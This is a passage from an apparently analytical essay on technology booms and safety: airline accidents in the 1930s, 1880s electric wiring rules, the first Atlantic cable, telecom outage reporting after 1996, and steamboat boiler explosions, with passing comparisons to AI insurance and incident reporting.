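Fatal airline accidents fell from 0.28 per million miles in 1931–1933, when Brown's contracts sheltered the large companies, to 0.11 in 1935–1937, after a new law had replaced his arrangements and let in a few more airlines. This is the opposite of what we would expect if competition was making airlines careless.

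The Act may have helped, but the improvement that followed is also weak evidence that it did. Fatal accidents per mile had been falling by about 20% a year since the early 1930s. At that pace, the airlines would have had nine fatal accidents in 1939 and 1940 together. They had five, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in nine.

The airlines also had more business in 1939, when passenger traffic rose by 42% and the share of seats filled rose from 50% to 56%, according to official figures in the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Report on Airline Traffic Survey Issued* (1940). If healthier finances made airlines safer, rising demand could explain some of the improvement in safety. The total of nine deaths also excludes ten passengers who died on an American airline's foreign and territorial services. With those services included, there was one death for about every 44 million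 passenger-miles.

In March 1940 the domestic airlines completed a whole year without a fatal accident, and Roosevelt congratulated them, according to the Civil Aeronautics Journal's *Airlines Fly Entire Year Without Accident* (1940). Three crashes later that year killed 45 people. (Economists found better ways to test the competition argument after Congress removed the controls on routes and fares in 1978, by comparing individual airlines' profits with their accidents.)

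### Regulation or better aircraft?

Licensing alone can't explain much of the airlines' progress. The government licensed private pilots too, yet their death rate hardly changed between 1929 and 1934, while the airlines' fatal accident rate fell by almost 80%. From 1939 to 1943, pilot error caused 68% of private accidents, compared with 38% of airline accidents, even though a license is supposed to show that a pilot is competent. Airlines also had professional crews, larger aircraft and radios, and they kept to the airways, where the government provided weather reports and navigation signals. By the end of the 1930s they were flying fast metal aircraft with equipment to remove ice from the wings.

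The government provided much of this better technology. It had 9 radio-range stations in 1929 and 244 in 1939, and it opened its first traffic control centers in 1936. *Taking Off* (McMillan Johnson, 2011) reports that federal job programs built almost 500 airports during the Depression and improved about as many more. Investors in aviation shares reputedly got back about five cents on the dollar, but the government kept expanding the taxpayer-funded navigation network that airlines depended on. British and American railroads, by contrast, had to pay for signals out of their own earnings, which were often poor after a boom.

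## What did the electricity booms of the 1880s do to safety?

In 1882 London investors put far more money into electric lighting than investors in any other country, but most of the companies collapsed before wiring much. The best-known dangers appeared in American cities, where rival companies strung high-voltage wires overhead. Fire insurers in both countries began writing wiring rules soon after the first fires. Those rules did much less to protect the men who worked on the wires, because fire insurers didn't pay when those men died.

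### London's electric shares

Early electric lights were either arc lamps or incandescent lamps. In an arc lamp, current jumps between two carbon rods. The lamp is noisy and its light is harsh, so it suited streets and railway stations. An incandescent lamp uses current to heat a thin filament inside a sealed glass bulb, giving a light gentle enough for a living room. In 1880 the Anglo-American Brush company bought the rights to sell the American inventor Charles Brush's arc lights outside North America. It then sold regional licenses to other new companies, which issued shares of their own.

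*The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) counts 39 electrical ventures that together raised £2.2 million in cash in 1882, about half of it for Brush and its licensees. Thomas Edison had raised only about £370,000 by the end of 1885. In May 1882, The Economist noted that the stock market valued £238,000 of Brush's capital at £1.7 million. A London correspondent quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting* wrote that investors were rushing into any scheme that could show "a spark of electricity".

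The boom lasted a few months. Shares in the most important licensee, run by the engineer Robert Hammond, fell from £12 in June to £3 at the end of the year. In August Brush's directors paid out all the cash from selling licenses as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their money.

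The boom brought in people who didn't know the work. Licensees' staff often understood little about electricity, and one company director, Lord Brabourne, said he couldn't discuss the difference between series and parallel wiring. (In series, the same current passes through every lamp in turn, while in parallel each lamp has its own branch.) Hammond expected a severe shortage of competent electricians and opened a training school in 1882 (Kennedy and Delargy, *Shorting the Future*, 2020).

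The bust had mixed effects. Brush's engineer had so little money that he couldn't introduce a better generator until 1884, and failed licensees sold their used equipment cheaply. But customers grew more careful and often refused to pay until the supplier had met a strict warranty. Without a count of fires or injuries, we can't tell whether Londoners were safer before or after the crash.

Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act during the boom, and it received royal assent on 18 August 1882, according to Grace's Guide's *Electric Lighting Act 1882*. Its main purpose was to stop electric companies from exploiting local monopolies as gas companies had. A private company could supply a district if the local authority didn't, but after 21 years the authority could buy the business for the second-hand value of its equipment, with nothing for future profits. The Commons had set the term at 15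 years, but the Lords lengthened it, according to Hansard.

The Act didn't cause the crash, because the shares had been falling since June. It probably discouraged later investment, since many companies waited to issue shares until Parliament extended the term to 42 years in 1888. Kennedy and Delargy treat the Act as a warning against regulating a technology before anyone understands it, which is close to Brunel's complaint about rules for iron bridges. But the provisions they object to concern ownership of the business, not safety measures such as insulating wires.

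### How electric light started fires

Current heats any wire it passes through, and the heat rises with the square of the current. Doubling the number of lamps on a parallel circuit doubles the current and quadruples the heat in the wire, perhaps enough to set fire to the wall behind it. Poor insulation let current leak into damp wood or gas pipes. Arc lamps also dropped sparks and bits of hot carbon, which was especially dangerous in a cotton mill.

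On 5 May 1881 the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* described an accident that had alarmed insurers. The next day Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". O'Reilly's textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes the letter and adds that New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year.

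In another common version of this figure, a single insurer reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. That would be about one fire for every three mills, an alarming rate, whereas 23 fires across all of New England might be a low one. Both versions are modern retellings. Even the more precise one is hard to interpret without knowing how large the fires were, how many months the count covered and how often similar mills burned when they used gas or oil lamps. The figure is good evidence that insurers had a problem, but it doesn't show how the risk of electric light compared with that of the lamps it replaced.

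### New York's overhead wires

Outdoors, the main danger was high voltage. Because power is voltage times current, a line at ten times the voltage needs only a tenth of the current to deliver the same power, and loses a hundredth as much power as heat in the same wire. Companies could use thinner, cheaper wire and reach customers farther away, but anyone who touched the line was much more likely to die.

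In New York, rival lighting companies ran these lines among the telegraph and telephone wires that already crowded the streets. If a lighting wire rubbed through its insulation and touched a telegraph wire, the current could travel along the telegraph wire to a pole some distance away, where a lineman might not know anything was wrong.

New York State passed laws in 1884 and 1885 requiring cities of at least 500,000 people to put all their electric wires underground. The 1885 law set up a commission to oversee the work, and in 1887 the legislature added the mayor and turned it into the Board of Electrical Control, according to the court report in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*. The telegraph company Western Union argued that the state had no power over its lines because federal law let it build along postal routes. In April 1889 the federal Circuit Court for the Southern District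 of New York rejected that argument and upheld the burial laws. Many wires were still overhead by then, five years after the first law.

Burying existing overhead wires was expensive, and the companies had little reason to hurry. Fall River, Massachusetts, a mill town that presumably had few overhead lighting wires to move, had banned them by February 1882, according to an Edison Electric Light Co bulletin.

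On 10 October 1889 the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported Mayor Hugh Grant's opinion that no insulation could make electric wires safe. The next day John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, touched a live wire while working on a telegraph pole at Chambers and Centre streets. He burned to death in full view of the street. h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* (2023) quotes the Evening World's lurid report from that evening and says it caused a panic.

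Other newspapers took up the subject. Four days later the Worcester Spy put the number of men killed by electric-light wires at two or three a week, or between 100 and 150 a year. That count, printed during a panic, isn't reliable, but the danger was real and affected more than linemen. Early that November a fallen telephone wire on Fourth Avenue, electrified by a lighting wire above it, killed a horse. The Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires* adds that the wire severely shocked the police sergeant who had come to look for it.

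The lighting companies went to court to keep the city from removing their wires. They won a temporary injunction but lost in December 1889, and city crews began cutting the wires down. The dispute continued into January 1891, when the New York Tribune's *Against Putting Up Poles Again* reported on a possible injunction against new overhead wires.

It is tempting to blame New York's wires on a speculative boom, but London is an awkward comparison. London had the share mania and few wires. New York had the wires, although American electrical companies relied much less on selling shares to the public. Companies that build quickly and compete for the same streets can apparently create these dangers however they raise their money. (The comparison is a rough one, since British local authorities could also obstruct companies that wanted to build.)

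### Safety as a sales argument

Much of what the public heard about electrical accidents came from electricity's competitors. In November 1881 the gas industry's trade journal published *Dangers of Electric Currents*, an article on accidents with electric lighting. Edison's company publicized gas accidents in turn, listing 78 deaths and 2,571 fires due to gas in its December 1882 bulletin. Gas lit far more buildings than electricity did, so these totals can't show which was safer for the same amount of use.

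Edison also blamed other electric companies. A January 1882 bulletin complained that fires from arc lights had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people" and that his incandescent system would suffer as a result.

By the late 1880s Edison's main rivals were companies such as Westinghouse that sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise its voltage to send it long distances and lower it again near the customer. Edison sold low-voltage direct current, which flows one way, and in New York he had put his mains underground from the start. He therefore stood to gain if the city turned against high-voltage overhead wires. The Sun reported that he agreed with Mayor Grant about insulation.

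Edison was largely right about insulation. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which his competitors helped to write, stated that wires, "however well insulated, should always be treated as bare". But the code also permitted circuits above 3,000 volts if the installer took enough precautions. High voltage was not unique to alternating current either, since many arc lights ran on high-voltage direct current. City officials could therefore have accepted Edison's view of insulation without concluding that everyone should buy his system.

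### Rules written by insurers

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued its first wiring rules on 19 October 1881, five months after Edison had assured it that there was no danger. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints the rules. Wires needed 50% more conductivity than the lamps required, which cuts the heat produced by a given current by a third. Arc-light wires had to be eight inches apart and easy to inspect. Arc lamps needed glass globes closed at the bottom to catch sparks, and the Board banned open lamps. Anyone who wanted electric light had to submit an application with details of the lamps, a sample of the wire at least three feet long, and an electrician's certificate of how much current the wire could carry.

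London's insurers moved almost as fast. In February 1882 the Phoenix Fire Office published a set of rules by its technical officer, Musgrave Heaphy. On 11 May, with the share boom close to its peak, the Society of Telegraph Engineers appointed a committee on electrical fires, whose members included Sir William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. It produced 19 rules in about six weeks. (Some histories give 11 May as the date of publication, but the Society's own *Rules and Regulations* (1882) give it as the date of the committee's appointment.)

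The speculative boom therefore didn't stop anyone from writing rules, but agreeing on a single set took much longer. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations* explains that insurers didn't recognize the engineers' authority, and by 1899 Britain had at least 26 sets of rules. A contractor wiring one house might have to satisfy both the electricity supplier's rules and those of the owner's insurer. By 1916 more than 50 insurers had adopted the engineers' version.

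The United States reached agreement sooner, though not smoothly. In August 1890 representatives of 14 insurance organizations met the main electrical manufacturers at Cape May, New Jersey. They formed a joint bureau to write national rules, but its president never called another meeting. William Brophy, an experienced wiring inspector, complained that insurers had since written new rules without the electrical companies. By 1895 five different codes were in use.

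Brophy was speaking in March 1896 at the first National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, which the electric companies' trade association had organized. The association's president, C. H. Wilmerding, said his members wanted a single code because rule changes often forced them to throw out large stocks of material. Nine national associations, including those of architects and street railways, sponsored the National Electrical Code that followed in 1897. It barred telegraph wires from sharing a cross-arm with power lines and required power stations without continuous leak detectors to test their circuits at least once a day.

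William Merrill was one of the insurers' delegates. NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019) identifies him as the founder of Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of a testing laboratory he started in 1894. An inspector can spot a loose wire but can't tell by looking whether a switch will overheat after a year of use. A laboratory can test a sample until it fails, and every insurer can then rely on the result. By 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, were revising their list of approved fittings every quarter. They advised mill owners to write both the code and the list into their contracts with electricians.

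### Why insurers could act during a boom

Fire insurers lost money when a building burned and gained nothing if one lighting company beat another to a new district, so high share prices gave them no reason to hurry. They also learned about dangers faster than their customers could. If bad wiring gave a building a 2% chance of fire each year, its owner would wait 50 years, on average, for a fire. An insurer with 1,000 such buildings would pay for about 20 fires a year and could start looking for a common cause.

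They could also enforce what they learned. Insurers already sent surveyors into buildings and could refuse to cover one with dangerous wiring. The Factory Mutuals alone insured about $700 million of property in 1896, so a mill owner couldn't easily ignore them. American railroads, by contrast, decided for themselves whether to buy safer couplers, and lost little money when a worker died for lack of them. (Insurers of AI companies would likewise need to bear the losses and be able to inspect.)

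This system worked only if the insurer knew about the wiring. At the 1896 conference, Brophy said that established contractors in Boston were ready to do the work properly, but that other men wired buildings for less than proper work would cost, told neither the insurers nor the city, and tried to hide what they had done. He said some put back overhead wires that the city had made owners take down, and claimed to have the fire department's permission.

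Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's electrical bureau, wanted laws to back up the rules where insurers were weak, and Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. It is uncertain how much these measures reduced fires, because measuring their effect would require comparing the number of fires per building with electric light before and after the rules.

### Deaths that cost insurers nothing

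All seven New York rules of 1881 dealt with wiring and lamps in buildings. Only three of the London engineers' 19 rules were listed under danger to people. No building burned when John Feeks died on his pole, so a fire insurer had nothing to pay.

A state labor official made the same point about factories in a report to the Maine Legislature (1911). He wrote that the cost of accidents fell "almost exclusively upon the wage earners", while property owners bore the cost of fires. Cities paid for fire engines and firemen. He thought workers' accidents caused a greater financial loss than fires, and he asked why the state shouldn't do as much to protect workers.

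Some fire rules protected workers anyway. Keeping telegraph wires off the power companies' cross-arms made a death like Feeks's less likely. The 1897 code also recommended surrounding some high-voltage machines with an insulated platform, so that a man had to stand on it to touch them. But rules written specifically for people who worked on electrical machines and lines came much later. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, first published its own in August 1914, almost 33 years after New York's insurers told building owners how far apart to keep their wires.

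## Did telecom booms produce unreliable networks?

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic failed in 1858 after carrying messages for less than a month. Its promoters had raised the money in a few weeks and promised investors a working line within ten months, which left almost no time for testing. It is harder to tell whether the American telecom boom of 1996 to 2001 made networks less reliable. Carriers had to report large outages by then, but the reporting rules left out much of what was built during the boom.

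Safety in telecommunications mostly means reliability, security and access to emergency help. Deaths are a poor measure because a dead line rarely kills anyone directly, but outages can disrupt other services that depend on telephone lines. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that an outage at one carrier in the fall of 1991 cut off most long-distance calls to and from New York City and disrupted the region's air traffic control. In 2014, a preventable coding error knocked out 911 service in areas with more than 11 million people.

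### Ten months to cross the Atlantic

In the 1850s, urgent news from England took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. Cyrus Field, an American who had made a fortune in paper, and John Watkins Brett, a British telegraph promoter, registered the Atlantic Telegraph Company in October 1856 to send such news by undersea cable. They offered £350,000 in shares and forecast a yearly return of more than 40%. Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, reports that investors took up all the shares within weeks. The cable would be more than six times as long as any laid before, and the promoters promised to have it working by the summer of 1857.

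The money came quickly, but there wasn't enough of it. Brunel, the railway engineer, reportedly thought that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million. Field and Brett judged that they could raise at most £350,000, so they planned a cable to fit that budget.

They chose the design just as fast. Nine days after the company was registered, its board asked manufacturers for prices. A committee of three, none of them a cable engineer, then picked a design in ten days. Its report didn't mention the electrical quality of the copper or the insulation. Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments and become the company's electrician, later said he had asked for three more months to test samples and that Field had replied, "Pooh, nonsense."

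The company badly needed those tests because a long underwater cable blurs signals. The cable stores some of the charge from each pulse and releases it gradually, so pulses run together unless the operator sends them slowly. William Thomson, a physicist who became one of the company's directors, had calculated that the resulting delay grows with the square of the cable's length if its thickness stays the same. A cable six times as long would have 36 times the delay. Doubling the width of both the copper and the insulation cuts the delay by three-quarters.

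Whitehouse rejected Thomson's law based on his own experiments, and the company came to argue that thin wires were better. Michael Faraday, the most respected electrical scientist in Britain, mistakenly supported this view. The chief engineer, Charles Bright, later said that he had favored nearly four times as much copper per mile and that the company had refused largely because of the expense.

The manufacturing was uneven too. The company split the contract between two rival firms to satisfy both, and their factories were more than 200 miles apart, so nobody could test the full length until the ships carrying the two halves met in Ireland. One half sat in the sun at Greenwich on unusually hot days, which melted many miles of its insulation. In early 1857 Thomson discovered that some copper wire sold for cables conducted nearly twice as well as other wire, but by the time he warned the board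 it was too late to change the cable.

He did persuade the company to require good copper when it ordered 900 miles of replacement cable. The supplier tested every coil of wire and raised its price from £40 to £42 a mile. At that rate, testing the copper for the original 2,500 miles would have cost £5,000, or about 1.4% of the company's capital.

### What killed the cable

The cable snapped in August 1857, during the first attempts to lay it, which gave the company an extra year. But the company had already made most of the cable and couldn't easily change the design. It meant to store the cable under water, where faults are easier to detect, but the tanks leaked, and the cable spent the winter in open sheds.

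Three more attempts failed in June 1858. When the ships completed the line on 5 August, the price of a £1,000 share jumped overnight from £340 to more than £900. Whitehouse's receivers hardly worked, so the operators in Ireland used a much more sensitive instrument invented by Thomson, which showed faint currents by moving a spot of light.

Whitehouse had also been sending pulses of probably thousands of volts into the cable, using induction coils five feet long. He stopped after a few days, but the Newfoundland station carried on. In a later test, two electricians pricked a wire's insulation with a needle, put the wire in seawater and connected it to such a coil. The current burned the pinprick into a hole nearly a tenth of an inch across.

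The board dismissed Whitehouse on 17 August, mainly for disobeying orders. The cable carried only a few isolated words after 1 September. Thomson's tests placed the main fault 200 to 400 miles from Ireland, probably too deep to repair. Hunt thinks the coils most likely worsened an existing fault. That seems fairer than the popular story that Whitehouse alone destroyed a sound cable with high voltage.

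### Haste or bad science?

Brett gave the best evidence that investors' expectations did harm. He admitted that the company had promised a cable by 1857 because it needed investors, and that the rush to meet that date caused many of its problems. He was one of the promoters who made the promise, so he had little reason to invent this.

But extra time alone might not have saved the cable. Whitehouse had months for testing in the winter of 1857–58 and spent much of it tinkering with his own devices. He measured a current by the weight it could lift with an electromagnet, which gave figures that other electricians couldn't compare with their own. Field was risking his own money as well as other people's, and as the company's largest investor he stood to lose heavily if the cable failed.

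Other cables failed without a rush of shareholders. The British government guaranteed investors' returns on a line from Suez to Karachi, laid in 1859 and 1860, if each section worked for a month. The sections broke down one after another, and no complete message ever traveled the whole route, yet taxpayers owed £36,000 a year. The comparison is imperfect because the guarantee gave the builders little reason to care what happened after the first month. By April 1861, companies had laid 11,364 miles of submarine cable around the world, but only a little over 3,000 miles still worked.

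Bad science was therefore probably the main cause, since it ruined cables that were funded in very different ways. Investor pressure made the problem worse by leading the company to commit to 2,500 miles of cable before anybody knew how to test it. The shortage of money also mattered, because it was a reason not to use thicker copper.

### The inquiry of 1859 to 1861

After the Atlantic and Red Sea cable failures, the government's Board of Trade and the Atlantic Telegraph Company each appointed four members to a joint committee. PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry* lists among the members Captain Douglas Galton, who had written the railway accident reports, and William Fairbairn, the engineer who later criticized the rules for iron bridges. Robert Stephenson, whose bridge at the Dee had collapsed in 1847, suggested experiments for the committee but died before its hearings began.

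The committee questioned dozens of witnesses and commissioned tests of materials. The tests showed that some commercial copper conducted almost as well as pure copper, while one Spanish sample conducted only 14% as well. The committee concluded that the failures came from "causes which might have been guarded against" with proper investigation beforehand. It recommended testing cables under water throughout manufacture.

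Hunt (2020), in *Redeeming Failure*, dates the committee's report to 1861 and says that it became the standard guide for British cable engineers. (PBS says that the findings weren't published until July 1863. In April 1861, according to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that work on the appendix was holding the report up.)

The committee's recommendations included standard electrical units, which let a buyer write a minimum quality into a contract and check that the supplier had met it. They also helped engineers find faults. If a mile of cable has a resistance of 5 units and an engineer on shore measures 1,000 units between the shore and a clean fault, the fault is 200 miles away.

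The next Atlantic cable, in 1865, had nearly three times as much copper per mile. According to the IET, the manufacturer tested it during production, and electricians tested it again on board ship. The tests on board detected several faults during laying, including places where iron wire had pierced the insulation, and the crew hauled the cable back to repair them. The cable still broke about two-thirds of the way across. In 1866 the same ship laid another cable successfully, then recovered the broken one and completed it.

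The contractors were to receive £500,000 for the 1866 cable whether or not it worked, and another £100,000 if it did. But the earlier promoters would also have profited from a working cable. The clearest difference was that engineers in 1866 could measure a cable's quality before laying it.

### The American boom of 1996 to 2001

The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 opened local telephone service to competition across the United States. The regional companies that had inherited most local lines from the Bell monopoly had to show that rivals could enter their local markets before selling long-distance service to their own customers. Many new carriers raised money from investors, often by borrowing, and laid far more optical fiber than their traffic required.

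Fiber could make a network more or less reliable. Two strands could carry 80,000 calls at once, so a careless digger could cut off far more people than before. Extra cables could provide a backup, but only if they followed a different route. Rival carriers often laid their cables side by side, where one digger could cut several of them.

Telephone networks were already having serious outages before the boom. GAO counted more than 1,000 in 1990 and 1991, affecting 69 million customers and lasting over three hours on average. In December 1991 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up a council to recommend ways to prevent outages. Two months later the FCC ordered carriers to report large ones.

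It soon settled on a threshold of 30,000 customers for 30 minutes, with separate rules for failures affecting 911 and major airports. Most reports filed from 1993 to 2000 used the main threshold, according to the industry's Network Reliability Steering Committee.

Shields, in *FCC outage reports*, a 1998 message to a mailing list for network operators, reproduces counts for the main long-distance carriers:

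| Outage reports | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AT&T | 15 | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| MCI | 12 | 19 | 9 | 15 |
| Sprint | 11 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| WorldCom | – | – | 7 | 13 |

AT&T, MCI and Sprint together filed 67 reports in the first two years and 80 in the next two. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, a rise at least this large would still happen by chance about one time in six, and growing traffic could also explain some of the increase. WorldCom, which grew by buying other companies, nearly doubled its reports in 1996, but the numbers were so small that this would happen by chance about one time in eight.

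These counts end in the boom's first year, so they provide a baseline, and a far better one than the railway deaths of the 1840s. The three older carriers filed 106 reports from 1993 to 1995. If the risk of an outage had risen by about 30% from 1997 to 1999, that many reports would usually be enough to distinguish the rise from chance. Where companies already have to report failures, researchers can test for erosion directly instead of waiting for rare disasters.

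Separating the outages by cause would make the test more informative. In one informal ranking of the reports from the late 1990s, cut cables were the most common cause, followed by power failures, mistakes by operators and maintenance staff, hardware faults and software errors. A construction boom should increase cable cuts, and a rush to hire beginners should increase operators' mistakes. If only power failures rose, the weather would be a better explanation than the boom.

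*Network reliability* (Snow, 2001) attributes large outages in American voice and data networks partly to market pressure, rapid technical change and complexity. Snow thought companies were installing and running equipment unreliably even though it was designed to tolerate faults. Hurried expansion might be expected to cause this. But the three causes arrived together, and a regulated monopoly adopting the same technology would also have faced rapid technical change and complexity.

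### What the reports missed

The reporting threshold of 30,000 customers excluded outages at many of the companies that a boom seems most likely to make careless. A new carrier with 20,000 customers could lose its whole network for a day without reaching the threshold. Local outage reports therefore came mainly from the established companies, the largest of which still owned 92% of the country's telephone lines at the end of 1998, according to GAO.

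Growth could also make a network look less reliable even if it failed no more often. Suppose an exchange that serves 25,000 customers fails for an hour every few years. If it grows to 35,000 customers, the same failure becomes reportable. An accurate comparison would need the number of exchanges of each size and the number and length of outages. Shields made a similar point about the carrier counts, which didn't account for network size or repair time.

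A failure could also begin at a company that didn't have to report. Telephone exchanges use a separate signaling network to set up calls, and smaller carriers often bought signaling service from a specialist. A failure at one such supplier, Illuminet, affected many carriers in the late 1990s. Some filed reports, some withdrew theirs and others never reported anything.

### More carriers to trust

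The same signaling network became a security problem as the number of carriers grew. Its designers had assumed it would connect only a few large telephone companies that could trust one another. An exchange would therefore often act on another company's message, such as a request to redirect a call, without checking that the sender was authorized to make it.

This arrangement gets weaker with every carrier that joins. Suppose each carrier has a 1% chance each year of letting an attacker into the signaling network. The chance that at least one does is about 5% a year with five carriers and 95% with 300, even if no carrier becomes more careless.

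The market was opened deliberately as a matter of policy, and the number of carriers would have grown somewhat even without speculative money. The boom probably sped this up by funding many entrants at once. Adding proper checks was then difficult because old and new equipment had to keep working together while everyone upgraded.

### When the money ran out

WorldCom, which had bought MCI and ran one of the largest internet networks, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. It was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time, and customers feared that their service would stop. Service continued because the law let the company keep operating while it renegotiated its debts. It left bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI.

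A bankrupt carrier's network can still be worth running. Suppose a carrier earns $10 million a year, spends $8 million on staff and electricity, and owes $5 million in interest. It can't pay all the interest, but its lenders would lose more if it shut down. Lenders have no such reason to keep a carrier running if it earns less than its running costs. In March 2001 NorthPoint, a bankrupt supplier of high-speed internet lines, shut down its network, and about 100,000 customers lost their connections. The bust therefore caused outages, mostly for customers of new companies that had never covered their costs.

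Damage that appears years later is harder to measure. WorldCom announced 17,000 job cuts shortly before its bankruptcy, and equipment makers reduced their research. Either could lead to later failures, but so could many other things. A company with too much fiber may also be able to cut some construction workers without neglecting maintenance.

In August 2004, while the industry was still recovering, the FCC extended its reporting rules to wireless, paging and satellite companies and to suppliers of signaling (FCC, 2004). Its proposal earlier that year had cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, so national security seems to have been a stronger motive than the bust.

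The new rules also measured outages in user-minutes, the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. A carrier generally had to report an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and reached 900,000 user-minutes. An outage affecting 30,000 users for half an hour meets that threshold, and so does one affecting 15,000 users for an hour, which the old threshold missed.

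The FCC didn't set minimum standards of service quality for telephone companies, and as of its figures for 2008 it still relied on monitoring. In 2015 it said that a decade of the wider reports had helped it spot worsening trends and encourage improvements across the industry. The FCC was judging its own program, and outsiders couldn't easily check its claim because it now treated the reports as confidential.

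There was some justification for secrecy, since a list of weak points would help an attacker. But the earlier reports had been public, so network engineers could compare AT&T's outages with WorldCom's in 1998. After 2004 the government had much better data on reliability, but customers had less to use when choosing a carrier. A system for reporting AI incidents would face the same choice between secrecy and disclosure.

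## Are new technologies just as dangerous without a boom?

Railways, aircraft, electric lighting and telecom networks all went through speculative booms, so their histories can't show on their own that booms cause harm. Suppose eight out of ten technologies that had a boom also had a major disaster within 20 years. If eight out of ten technologies that grew without a boom had one too, speculation would make no visible difference. If only two did, it might matter a great deal. A researcher who studies only booms can't tell which is true, a limitation statisticians call a selection problem.

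American steamboats are a useful test case because they were new and dangerous but had no great share mania. Self-driving cars allow a comparison within a single boom, in which several companies ended up with very different safety records.

### Steamboats without a share mania

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, studied steamboats on the Mississippi and other western rivers. In 1840 two to four people owned about half of the boats, and five or more owned nearly a third. Companies rarely owned boats until the very end of the period, and in 1860 they still owned only 6.5% of them. The public therefore had few steamboat shares to speculate in. A speculative boom in land and canals, which ended in the panic of 1837, probably brought the boats extra business, though.

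River traffic grew quickly anyway. Passengers and crew traveled 50 million miles in 1825 and 706 million in 1839. Multiplying the paper's yearly accident rates by these distances gives the totals below, with deaths rounded to the nearest ten. The totals cover only boiler explosions, not fires or collisions with sunken trees.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
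| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–29 | 17 | 90 | 38 | 200 |
| 1830–39 | 80 | 920 | 21 | 240 |
| 1840–49 | 102 | 840 | 9.5 | 78 |
| 1850–52 | 42 | 640 | 7.7 | 120 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 580 | 2.3 | 28 |

The 1850s as a whole had 83 explosions and about 1,110 deaths. The number of explosions is a better guide to the trend than the number of deaths, because a single explosion could cause most of a year's deaths. The *Moselle* explosion near Cincinnati in April 1838 killed 151 people, more than half of that year's total.

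### Why the boilers burst

Fire weakens a boiler's metal where there is no water behind it. On early steamboats, the pump that refilled the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept making steam. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Engineers knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but they didn't know why. Many had little experience, and some had apprenticed for only three months, because the trade was growing faster than it could train people. A speculative boom can cause the same shortage of trained engineers, but the shortage can evidently occur without a boom.

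In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it.

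Few people on the rivers learned of this, because only 500 copies were printed apart from the Institute's own journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and other states followed. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective, since they applied only to travel within each state. Congress was slow to act, which *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes to opposition from owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere.

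The *Moselle* disaster finally persuaded Congress to pass a law in 1838 requiring owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year. Owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, and these fees were his only income. The Act set no standards for these inspections, and many were perfunctory or fraudulent. It also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and it exposed crews to manslaughter charges. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), a federal court in New York held that prosecutors didn't have to prove willful misconduct by a captain. Yet few victims sued, partly because many owners were too poor to be worth suing.

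Steamboat explosions per mile fell by 56% between the five years ending in 1838 and the next five. But the rate was already falling, and Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 Act in their statistical model. The end of the 1830s boom might also have contributed to the drop.

The 1852 Act was much stronger. It created a federal inspection service, so inspectors no longer depended on owners for their pay. They licensed engineers and pilots, and once a year they tested each passenger boat's boiler by pumping water into it at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would fail without a fire under it or passengers aboard. Boats also needed an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering.

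Explosions fell from 14 a year in 1850–52 to about six a year in 1853–60, although people traveled over 40% more miles a year. The paper's projections imply that about 131 explosions would have occurred from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, instead of the actual 47. Equipment that spread just before the Act, including pumps that worked while a boat was stopped, may explain some of the drop. But the explosion rate was only slightly lower in 1850–52 than in the 1840s, and 1852 fitted the data better as the start of the improvement than any other date the researchers tried. Some requirements were unpopular. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes engineers' resistance to the Evans safety guard, a patented device that the Treasury Department had introduced.

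Steamboat boilers killed about 3,070 people on the western rivers in 36 years without a speculative boom in shares. Novelty probably explains part of the danger, since the explosion rate fell by three-quarters between the late 1820s and the 1840s, before Congress had passed an effective law. Weak liability probably made the danger worse, but tougher liability rules did little when owners couldn't pay damages. American railroads, which could pay, became more careful after a 1908 law made it easier for workers to sue. Inspection made steamboats safer after the threat of lawsuits had failed to. A boom might still have made the boats more dangerous.

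### Uber in Tempe
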